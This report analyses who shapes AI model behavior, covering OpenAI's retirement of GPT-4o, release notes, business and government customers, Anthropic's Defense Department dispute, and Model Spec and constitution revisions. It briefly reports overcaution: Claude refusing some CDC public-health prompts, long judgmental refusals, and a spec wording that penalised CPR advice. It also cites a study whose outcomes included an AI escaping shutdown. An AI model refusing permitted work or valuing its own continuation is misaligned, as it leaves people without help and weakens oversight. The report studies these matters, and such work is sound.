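OpenAI (2026) said it was removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, because newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities that users had missed, and because only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put daily users at "hundreds of millions", which would mean several hundred thousand people still chose GPT-4o.

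The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was with the people who could use it. Free users had no access to it after August, but OpenAI appears to have included them in the total. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could use it.

Users protested again, but OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway. The August protest had won paying users about six more months with the model. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use it in custom versions of ChatGPT for another seven weeks, until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

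The protest may also have affected later models. OpenAI says the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Within days of the protest, before either model existed, Altman had promised a warmer one, so the company did not invent this explanation afterward.

But OpenAI was also worried about people who might leave without complaining. In October 2025, Turley told staff they faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. OpenAI might have made the model warmer under that pressure even without the protest. Departures are harder to interpret than complaints, because people who stop using an app seldom explain why.

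### The reasons in OpenAI's release notes

OpenAI attributes several other changes to users in its release notes. One rollback in the same notes had a different trigger.

| Date | Change | Reason OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2024 | New version of GPT-4o | Experiments and feedback showed that users "tend to prefer" it |
| May 14, 2025 | GPT-4.1 added to ChatGPT for paying users | "Popular demand" after its success with developers |
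| June 6, 2025 | o4-mini snapshot withdrawn | Automated monitoring found more content flags |
| January 10, 2026 | Shorter thinking time | Users "prefer faster responses" |
| March 3, 2026 | Fewer caveats and dead ends in GPT-5.3 Instant | "User feedback" on tone, relevance and flow |

These notes are evidence of how OpenAI explains its decisions, but they don't prove what caused them. The 2024 entry is especially hard to check because OpenAI said it could not describe exactly how the new answers, which users apparently preferred, differed from the old ones.

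The shorter thinking time has at least two other possible explanations. In early December 2025, Altman had told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, among other things, according to a memo that Newsday described, citing the Wall Street Journal. Shorter thinking also saves computing power. OpenAI may well have seen that users preferred faster answers, but a user notices a ten-second wait much more easily than a slightly worse answer. To learn whether users would accept worse answers in exchange for speed, the company would have to tell them about the loss in quality.

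A similar doubt applies to a change OpenAI made that December, when it stopped automatically using a reasoning model to answer harder questions from free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. The company said it wanted to give users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). Gizmodo attributed the change to saving money in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. A claim that users wanted a change deserves less trust when the change also saves the company money.

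Demand is a more natural explanation for GPT-4.1. The model was already available through the API, and developers liked it. Adding it to a menu gave paying users another option without changing anyone's default. OpenAI removed it nine months later, on the same day as GPT-4o.

The entries on tone are harder to assess because they describe changes in different directions. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Less than three weeks later, it made the same model "more measured and grounded". In March it cut teaser phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant, and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant less prone to long answers and bullet points, two features that raters in the PRISM data had rewarded. OpenAI could have found users who wanted each of these changes, but the notes don't include the number who asked for them or wanted the opposite.

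OpenAI's monitoring software prompted the rollback of an o4-mini snapshot meant to improve the length of the model's answers, so no user had to complain. The staff who decided what the software should look for had more influence on that rollback than any user did. OpenAI had no such check for flattery in April 2025, so the problem was exposed only when the public complained.

### One complaint, opposite wishes

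Users may ask for different things, even when a company wants to do what they ask. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 1,500 short descriptions, also from PRISM, of how people would instruct an AI model to behave. The most common request was truthfulness, made by 49 percent. But some people wanted claims backed by expert consensus, some wanted to hear every side and decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others might find offensive. Making a model defer more to experts would please the first group but annoy the last.

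Complaints about bias conflict even more sharply. Eighteen percent of participants did not want AI to push opinions on them or be biased. One objected to a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and another to a "white male eurocentric" one. Both could tell the company that its model is biased, but a change that satisfied one would probably make the other angrier.

People also disagreed about how human a model should seem. Of the 229 who mentioned it, 131 were in favor, 76 were against and 22 had mixed feelings. Among the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 106 wanted them and 38 did not. These answers are from 2023, and the counts are uncertain because two people who coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. They still help explain how OpenAI could make GPT-5.1 warmer after one wave of complaints and then hear that it was overfamiliar.

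Many participants attached conditions, such as that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Users can express such a condition through a setting but not through a thumbs-up. OpenAI has increasingly responded to such disagreements by giving users more settings. A user who turns down the model's warmth gets the behavior she wants, but the default stays the same for everyone else.

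### Which users a company hears

Payment clearly affected whose protest succeeded. OpenAI said it brought GPT-4o back after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who are paying subscribers, and only paying users regained access. Large customers have even more control over when they move to a new model. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, they can switch some older models back on for a limited time.

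Free users may have more influence through A/B tests and ratings, where the number of users matters more than revenue. OpenAI does not publish who takes part in its tests or whether it gives some groups extra weight. In October 2026, paying users got GPT-6 Sol and users of the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Free users' clicks on Luna's answers may therefore be weak evidence of how they would like Sol to behave.

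Location also affects whose behavior can shape a model. When OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, that September, it left out Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so the first individual subscribers whose behavior could shape the agents lived elsewhere.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found some regional differences in what people want. Participants from German-speaking Europe were 21 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty, and Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. The analysis was exploratory, so some of these differences may be due to chance. All the participants spoke English, and few came from the Global South. Much less is known about what people who use AI only in other languages would ask for.

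An overall average can conceal their reactions. Suppose that 90 percent of the people in a test write in English and their satisfaction rises by 1 point, while the other 10 percent write in Portuguese and theirs falls by 5. The average still rises:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points

A company that looked only at the average would release the new version. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the April 2025 update breaks down the test results by language or country.

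## Business and government customers

An ordinary user who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can adjust a few settings, complain or leave. A business that builds on the same model can also write its own system prompt, choose which version to run and sometimes train a private copy. These changes affect only what the business's own customers see, so the business has to persuade the developer if it wants to change the default behavior for everyone.

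### A bank's assistant

Suppose a bank builds an assistant on a developer's model, and the bank's lawyers don't want the assistant to recommend particular investment funds. An auditor asks the assistant 1,000 questions about savings, then asks the model the same questions with no system prompt.

| Answers that recommend a fund (invented) | Bank's assistant | Model's default |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% | 40% |
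| After the bank writes a system prompt | 2% | 40% |
| After the developer releases a new version | 2% | 25% |

The system prompt lowered the bank's figure by 38 points and did not change anyone else's. The bank can confirm this in an afternoon by removing the prompt and asking again.

The bank had also asked the developer to make the model more careful about investments, but its request may explain only part of the 15-point fall in the default. If two insurers had made the same request, and the developer would have lowered the figure to 27 percent instead of 25 without the bank, then the bank's influence on the default was only 2 points. The auditor could not learn this from the tests.

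The developer's own rules take priority over the bank's instructions, so the bank cannot remove every restriction. If the developer offers fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, the bank can also train its copy of the model to behave in ways that are hard to describe in a prompt. This risks side effects like those Han found after training a model to write shorter answers.

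The bank may want to avoid the developer's changes altogether. OpenAI gives API customers a name, chat-latest, that always points to a model currently in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved that name to a new snapshot on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It advises businesses to use its other named models for finished products. A bank that pins its assistant to one of those other models can usually put off the next change until it has tested the new version.

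Pinning a model version doesn't prevent every change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, then three days later fixed a fault in how both read images, without changing their names. It recommended that customers who used images rerun their tests. OpenAI also retires old models. On August 26, it gave customers six months to stop using four transcription models. A business that moves to a newer model can lose some controls. GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers set the temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. It also doesn't return the probabilities of those words, so outsiders can't use Chauvin and colleagues' cheap test to check whether the model has changed.

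### How far local instructions reach

A few words about the task can change the values a model expresses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. One line before the options named the task, and another after them told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

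In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. They answered each question 20 times with the countries in each order, for a total of 126,000 prompts per model. In the second, they compared 50 outcomes, including a death being prevented in a particular region, a gift of $1 million and an AI escaping shutdown. The two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

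For the countries, the researchers compared every pair of tasks for each model and question. The choices differed significantly in 37 percent of 300 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33 of 60. The researchers also tested whether smaller changes to the prompt or settings had a similar effect on Llama-3.3-70B:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference |
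|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording, with the same meaning | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

These figures show how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was. The average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries moved by 1.9 places out of 15 on subjective questions and by 0.4 on factual ones.

The models' broad priorities hardly changed in the second experiment, where the rankings of all 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Still, 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for no regions in the other tasks.

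Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much a model values one outcome relative to another in each of five tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio was 2.47 times the lowest. Some gap would appear even if nothing had changed, because the estimates are uncertain. Between two tasks, the ratios typically differed by a factor of 1.55. When nine models wrote freely on 100 topics, their scores for emotion and personality usually differed by less than a percentage point. Forced choices may therefore exaggerate how different ordinary answers would look.

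These experiments are indirect evidence about businesses, since none of the tasks came from a company's system prompt. A bank's prompt has more authority than a line about a school essay and is usually much more detailed, so it could well change a model's answers more. The experiments also don't show whether the model's preferences changed or it was predicting what a Reddit user would write. Either way, the effect depends on instructions that the customer controls, and the model's weights stay the same.

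### Versions for particular customers

A developer can also build a separate version of a model for one group of customers, which changes more than a prompt can without changing the general default. US defense agencies have used such a version, Claude Gov, since March 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

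When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said that it had built them based on feedback from government customers and that they refused less often when given classified material. This is one of the clearest public cases of customers changing a model's behavior, but it rests on Anthropic's own account, which included no refusal rates.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for public health work, but the court's account doesn't specify what they changed. Nothing in the account suggests that Claude also began refusing fewer prompts from other customers.

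Other specialized versions include OpenAI's GPT-6 Rosalind, for biology research, and GPT-6 Cyber, for security testing. OpenAI restricts Rosalind to approved organizations. In its changelog, OpenAI explains what the two models are for but doesn't name any customer who asked for them.

### When customers change the default

AI companies sometimes credit business customers with shaping a general release. In its April 2025 launch post for GPT-4.1, OpenAI said that working closely with software developers had helped it optimize the model for the tasks they cared about most. In OpenAI's own tests, unnecessary edits to code fell from 9 percent with GPT-4o to 2 percent with GPT-4.1. OpenAI reported both a source of influence and a measured change, which it usually does not do in its release notes. But a better coding model would probably have made fewer unnecessary edits anyway, and OpenAI did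 not estimate how much of the drop came from working with developers. The next month it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, so the developers' preferences also affected a model available to subscribers who had never written code.

When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said it had optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems and more for the ways businesses use language models. This is evidence that business use affected what Anthropic trained for, but it doesn't establish that any business asked for the change, since Anthropic could have reached the same decision by studying how people used its products.

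Launch posts also tend to quote customers who tried the model early and liked it. These quotes are evidence of agreement, and the developer chooses which to print. OpenAI's changelog is less promotional, but none of its entries from late May to early November 2026 attributes a change in a model's behavior to a customer.

Some claims that customers influence a model rest only on revenue. VentureBeat reported in August 2025 that two coding products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, supplied a large share of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to care what their makers thought of Claude, but the revenue figures are not evidence that either company changed the model. Improvements in Claude's coding could also have been meant for Anthropic's own engineers, who write code with Claude, or for its other customers, most of whom would welcome them. More convincing evidence would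 be a change made soon after one large customer asked for it, which suited that customer's product and hardly anyone else's.

### The US government's purchasing rules

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued the implementing guidance on December 11. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts and collect documents from vendors, such as a usage policy and a description of the model. They also need a way for users to report bad answers. These rules cover only what the government buys, so a vendor could in principle comply by offering a separate government version and leaving its public product unchanged.

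OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias while the budget office was preparing its guidance. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from different political positions, and had an AI model grade the answers for signs of bias, such as presenting only one side of an issue. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides and had an AI model judge whether Claude treated both equally well.

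| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 12 | OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that stresses intellectual freedom |
| July 23 | Trump signs the order |
| August 5 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.1 |
| August 7 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| September 29 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| October 9 | OpenAI publishes its bias test |
| November 13 | Anthropic publishes its bias test |
| December 11 | The budget office issues its guidance |

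The order cannot explain OpenAI's emphasis on intellectual freedom, which came five months earlier. It is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's report that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than earlier models. OpenAI released GPT-5 only 15 days after the order, so most of the training must have been finished when the order was issued.

In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.1, released 13 days after the order, scored 95 percent for even-handedness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released almost eight weeks after Opus 4.1, scored 94. If the order had prompted Anthropic to retrain Claude, the later model might have scored higher. The comparison is rough, though, because the two models differ in other ways and scores so close to 100 leave little room for improvement.

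The timing does not rule out government influence. Trump had taken office in January 2025, and his allies had complained about liberal bias in AI for much longer, so companies may have acted before there was an order. The order itself is more likely to have affected the decision to publish. Anthropic had agreed in August to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government, and a vendor that has to satisfy buyers about neutrality can point to a test on which its model scored 94 percent. Neither company has said that it acted because of the order.

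### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, put far more pressure on a single vendor, Anthropic. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the department already had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. For example, it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In talks that began in autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove the remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

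On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the government's terms. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

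The department therefore changed the terms that Anthropic was willing to offer, though not the two it cared about most. There is no public evidence that it changed Claude's behavior. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the restrictions were only contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them through software nor see the department's prompts. Removing the restrictions would not have changed Claude's answers. Anthropic gave up a lot of money to keep them, including an agreement worth up to $200 million, which is a good reason to doubt that large customers always get what they want.

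Two courts have since considered how much control Anthropic keeps over a model after delivery. In California, Judge Rita Lin found on August 27 that Anthropic had no such control. A deployed Claude model is static, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and the department tests each replacement before approving it. She set aside one designation and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

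On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well. But they reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

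Both courts could be right about the technology. Like the bank with a pinned snapshot, the department has a version that nobody can change, but it will eventually need a new one, and the developer decides how to train that. The rulings differ mainly because they apply different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the appeals court read the other law as covering any person who might manipulate a product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) points out that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, ordinary retraining by any vendor might count as manipulation. CCIA is an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, but the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, raised a similar objection.

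ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the August ruling remained in effect after the appeal decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

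The dispute may have affected other companies more. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. If rivals loosened their terms or retrained their models for that reason, comparing Claude with those models would underestimate the department's influence on the industry.

Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) tested how such a switch can affect routine work by asking commercial models to score policy documents on five dimensions, including national security and civil rights. They used 91 model policies first, then 883 other documents on AI governance. Grok typically put more than 70 percent of the weight on a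 single dimension, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognize several goals in the same policy. In one export rule, ChatGPT and Claude identified cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements that Grok missed even with the same checklist. An agency that replaced Claude with Grok could therefore get a different reading of that rule even if neither company had changed its model.

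## Company policy teams and written specifications

When a bank asks for a more careful default, or a government asks for a more permissive one, someone at the AI company has to decide whether to make the change. OpenAI and Anthropic both have staff who write such decisions into a specification for the company's models. These staff may have more influence over a model's behavior than anyone whose requests they handle, or they may only be recording what researchers, product managers and executives have already decided.

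### How OpenAI revises its Model Spec

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it revises its Model Spec. Anyone at the company can comment on the text or propose a change, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. Many more give input from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs. "A broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" then approves the final version.

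OpenAI does not name these approvers or explain what happens when they disagree. It says only that real consensus is often possible once staff write down the tradeoffs precisely. An outsider therefore can't tell whether, for example, the legal department could block a rule the safety team wanted.

Most updates come from four recurring sources, according to OpenAI:

- Members of the public point out confusing rules or bad behavior by the models.
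- Staff notice problems during development and testing, such as a rule that reasonable people read in different ways.
- The company changes a broader policy on behavior or safety, and the Spec has to match it.
- The company develops new capabilities or products that the Spec does not yet cover, such as agents that act on a user's behalf.

Only the first source is explicitly external, but outside pressure can also lead to changes attributed to the others. For example, if a regulator persuaded OpenAI to adopt a stricter safety policy, the resulting edit to the Spec would probably count as a policy update. One of the Spec's three opening goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which gives staff a reason to consider what governments will tolerate even when no government has made a request.

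Every outside proposal to change the Spec must go through this internal review, whether it comes from a user, a customer, a regulator or a public consultation. Outsiders have no vote, and OpenAI decides when and how to ask for their views. One channel, the form on OpenAI's *The Model Spec Feedback*, is now closed. Constantin reported that in October 2026 the company again asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

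### Revisions from February 2025 to October 2026

OpenAI published at least seven versions of the Spec in this period. The reasons and credits in the table come from OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) for the first version and from its release notes for most of the others. The entry for the last version also draws on OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and on the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Some release notes link to longer posts, so the table may omit people whom OpenAI thanked only in those posts.

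| Date | Main changes | Reason OpenAI gave | Outside party credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12, 2025 | More emphasis on customization and intellectual freedom; a fuller account of when to refuse | Feedback on the first version, alignment research and experience with real use | People who sent feedback; about 1,000 participants in pilot studies, for "some modifications" |
| April 11, 2025 | No entry in the release notes | No entry | No entry |
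| September 12, 2025 | Root level placed above System; new rules for agents | Models were moving beyond chat | The public, for several improvements |
| October 27, 2025 | More guidance on mental health; clearer rules on the authority of tool outputs | To support well-being and clarify complex interactions | None |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | Teenagers' developmental needs | None |
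| August 18, 2026 | Clearer guidance on teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits | Clarity; some guidance for older models was outdated | None |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values; most detailed style guidance removed | More capable models need judgment where instructions run out | None |

The version of April 11, 2025 is on OpenAI's website, but the release notes have no entry between March 27 and April 16. In February, the company had said it would no longer write a blog post for every update.

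### Counting who gets credit

Counting whose input changed the Spec requires a coding rule, a fixed way of assigning each entry to a category. The last column of the table uses a strict rule that credits an outside party only if OpenAI identifies it and says that its input led to a change in that version. A reason such as users' well-being does not count as a party, and the coder may not infer who wanted a change from who benefits from it.

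By this rule, OpenAI credited outsiders in two of the seven versions and in none of the four most recent. Counting individual changes instead of versions would give the public a smaller share, because in the September 2025 version, one of the two, OpenAI tied the public's input only to "several other improvements", not to the new top level of authority or the rules for agents.

Some entries are hard to code. One entry in the October 2026 changelog, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reads: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." Users can now override this rule, so one coder might credit users. Another might credit business customers, who can also override it, because those who want agents to work with fewer interruptions had an obvious reason to ask for the change. A third might attribute the change to new products, because OpenAI had added the rule in September 2025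 in connection with the release of ChatGPT Agent. The edit could also be simple tidying. Mowshowitz mentions an assessment by Opus, Anthropic's AI model, that it made no functional difference, given what users could already do.

The strict rule ignores all of these guesses. In its release note, OpenAI mentions revised guidance on side effects but gives no reason for this edit and credits nobody, so the code is "none". Another coder should reach the same answer, so the count is a reliable record of whom OpenAI credits. However, an outsider may still have asked for a change coded "none".

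The count also gives a new section the same weight as a changed word, and it relies on the company's description of each change. OpenAI described much of what it removed in October 2026 as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that this included material on loving humanity and being curious, which had once been whole sections with more authority than ordinary style guidelines. A coder who read only the release note would have recorded a change in style.

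A more serious gap is that a changelog leaves out failed proposals. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 proposals and OpenAI accepts 10, while its legal department makes 12 and OpenAI also accepts 10. The changelog would show 10 changes from each group, even though outsiders succeeded 1 percent of the time and the lawyers 83 percent. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) argues that "a constitution that stores only winners cannot be audited for capture." As a remedy, it proposes that where people still disagree about a rule after informed discussion, an AI constitution should keep the minority's version beside the main one, along with who proposed it and why.

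Readers also need the old texts to check a company's account of its changes. *Silent Revision* (2026) examined 19 revisions of AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will handle severe risks from their models. Developers published a full marked-up comparison for five of the revisions and an itemized list of changes for six. Anthropic lists the changes across four versions of another of its frameworks but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody can compare the list with them. OpenAI's dated versions of the Spec allow this comparison.

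*Silent Updates* (2026) scores AI providers partly on whether their changelogs describe individual changes in behavior, including changes to refusals and safety filters. A company could describe every such change without mentioning the customer, official or employee who asked for it.

### Two constitutions for Claude

Anthropic's constitution is used more directly in training than many company rulebooks are. In Constitutional AI, as Beltoft and colleagues describe it, the model first learns from answers revised to fit excerpts from the constitution. In the second stage, the constitution replaces human preference labels as the source of feedback on the model's answers.

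The constitution Anthropic published in May 2023 was mostly a list of short principles for choosing between two answers. Anthropic did not name the employees who wrote it, but it did name their sources, which included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, and the rules DeepMind had written for its research chatbot, Sparrow. Other principles came from Anthropic's own research or were meant to reflect non-Western perspectives. The company acknowledged that the selection reflected its own choices.

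The January 2026 version is a much longer text, addressed mainly to Claude, that explains the reasons for its guidance. Anthropic named Amanda Askell, who leads its work on Claude's character, as the primary author. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky made major contributions. The company sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models but relied mainly on its own reasoning. It did not present the text as a selection of principles from other documents.

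Beltoft and colleagues argue that readers should be able to trace each statement in a constitution to the knowledge, assumption or reference that justifies it, and to see who wrote the document and for whom. The 2023 version did better at naming outside references, and the 2026 version is much clearer about its authors and their reasons. Neither gave outsiders a binding say, which Beltoft and colleagues distinguish from consultation, where a company asks for people's views without having to act on them.

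Crediting a source is also only limited evidence of its influence. The diplomats who drafted the Universal Declaration in 1948 had no part in Anthropic's decision. Without their text, Anthropic's staff could have found support for freedom and equality in many other texts. An expert who commented on the 2026 draft might have had more influence, but a researcher would need the comment and the drafts from before and after it to establish that.

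OpenAI says its Spec, by contrast, is written mainly for people. The Spec describes the behavior the company wants but not how to produce it. Mowshowitz also distinguishes the Spec's rules of action from the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. He thinks the October 2026 revision, if anything, widened the difference. An edit to a single sentence may therefore be easier to connect to a test question at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where it could have a broader effect that is harder to trace.

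### Whether models follow the documents

*SpecEval* tested 16 models from six developers in 2025. It used OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's 2023 constitution and DeepMind's Sparrow rules, which together contain 118 statements about how a model should behave. GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each statement, 2,360 in total.

For the main results, the researchers had each company's model judge its own answers, reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic's models complied with their developer's rules 81.6 percent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 percent and Google's 64 percent.

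These figures do not rank the companies fairly, because each had a different document to follow. Google's was three years old and written for another chatbot. The researchers also chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so the scores do not estimate how often the models broke rules in ordinary use. All the models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now have newer replacements.

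Claude models complied with OpenAI's Spec better overall than OpenAI's own models did, even though Anthropic had no reason to train Claude on it. Both companies want their models to be honest and useful, so a model can comply with much of a document that had no influence on it. High compliance is therefore weak evidence that a document governs a model's behavior.

Unusual rules are a better test of whether a specification shapes a model's behavior. At the time, OpenAI's Spec told models to keep most refusals to about a sentence, without preaching. GPT models generally did this well. Claude models scored better overall but often gave long refusals with comments a user could find judgmental. This suggests that the rule, or the decision behind it, shaped OpenAI's models, though OpenAI could also have written the rule to describe a habit its models already had.

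OpenAI changed that rule in September 2025, when it adopted "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near safety limits more helpful and transparent. A researcher with saved answers from GPT models and Claude could use this change for a difference-in-differences test. If GPT models' refusals became longer and more informative after the change and Claude's did not, that would strengthen the case that OpenAI's decision affected its models' behavior. If the GPT models had changed before September, the new text probably described a decision OpenAI had already put into practice.

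*SpecEval* also tested models against a statement in OpenAI's Spec that told them to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to admit their lack of training and give only generic advice. Because of this wording, the judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. The researchers considered this a fault in the statement, since CPR would help to prevent the harm. If a company used the same statement and judge to reward answers in training, a model could learn to withhold first-aid instructions.

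OpenAI's own test, Model Spec Evals, is broader but shallower. Guo and Wolfe describe a typical prompt, in which a business has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, no matter what, and a user asks for three. The model complies only if it writes one. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that passed |
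|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance. The 2-point drop from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking could be due to chance, because with 596 prompts the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points if the answers are independent. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it was also the grader and may have favored answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe had people label sample answers to check the scoring criteria, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

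The test covers 225 points in the Spec, so each has fewer than three prompts on average. That is enough to assess a model overall, but not to determine whether rewriting one rule changed its behavior. The prompts are also mostly simple, everyday requests without images or agents. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight rules by importance or by how often they matter in real use.

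The Spec usually runs zero to three months ahead of the models, so a low score on a new rule may only mean that training has not caught up. OpenAI treats training that contradicts the Spec as a serious bug, but it may fix the bug by changing either the model's behavior or the Spec. Changing the Spec would raise compliance without changing the model.

On October 29, 2026, the day it published the reorganized Spec, OpenAI also updated the GPT-6 model for people on its Free and Go plans, or not signed in, to make it more concise and less flattering, according to the release notes that Releasebot reproduces. OpenAI left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged, even though the same new Spec applied to it. Publishing the text was therefore not enough to change a model's behavior, although the same internal decision could have led to both the new text and the update. An auditor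 who tested only the free product might wrongly conclude that the new Spec had reduced flattery.

### How much power the writers have

Policy staff could hold decisive power for several reasons. Outsiders' proposals need approval from them and their colleagues, and their wording affects how AI graders judge a model. They also write the defaults, which matter most for the many users who never change a setting. When two good aims conflict, such as honesty and warmth, somebody has to decide which takes priority. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models would not remove this need, because intelligence alone does not determine which values to put first.

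OpenAI says that much of its Model Spec summarizes earlier work on behavior, safety and policy, and that a lot of the writing "is really translation" of that work into simpler and more consistent language.

The dates mostly support this description. OpenAI released the retrained GPT-5 Instant on October 3, 2025, and added the expanded mental-health guidance to the Spec 24 days later. It had credited mental-health experts with guiding the model update but did not mention them in the Spec's release note, so a count of only the credits for Spec revisions would have missed them.

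In September 2025, OpenAI linked its new Model Spec rules for agents to a product it had already released. In August 2026, it deleted advice that its newer models no longer needed. It has also announced many behavior changes without revising the Spec, including the reduction in teaser phrases in March 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update even though the Spec had a rule against flattery.

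Policy staff may still influence how a model behaves. The people who wrote the mental-health guidance in October may also have helped decide what the model should learn in September. The guidance came too late to have caused the September change, but its date doesn't show who decided on that change. A rule first written to record a change can also guide later training and tests, and staff can cite it against a future proposal.

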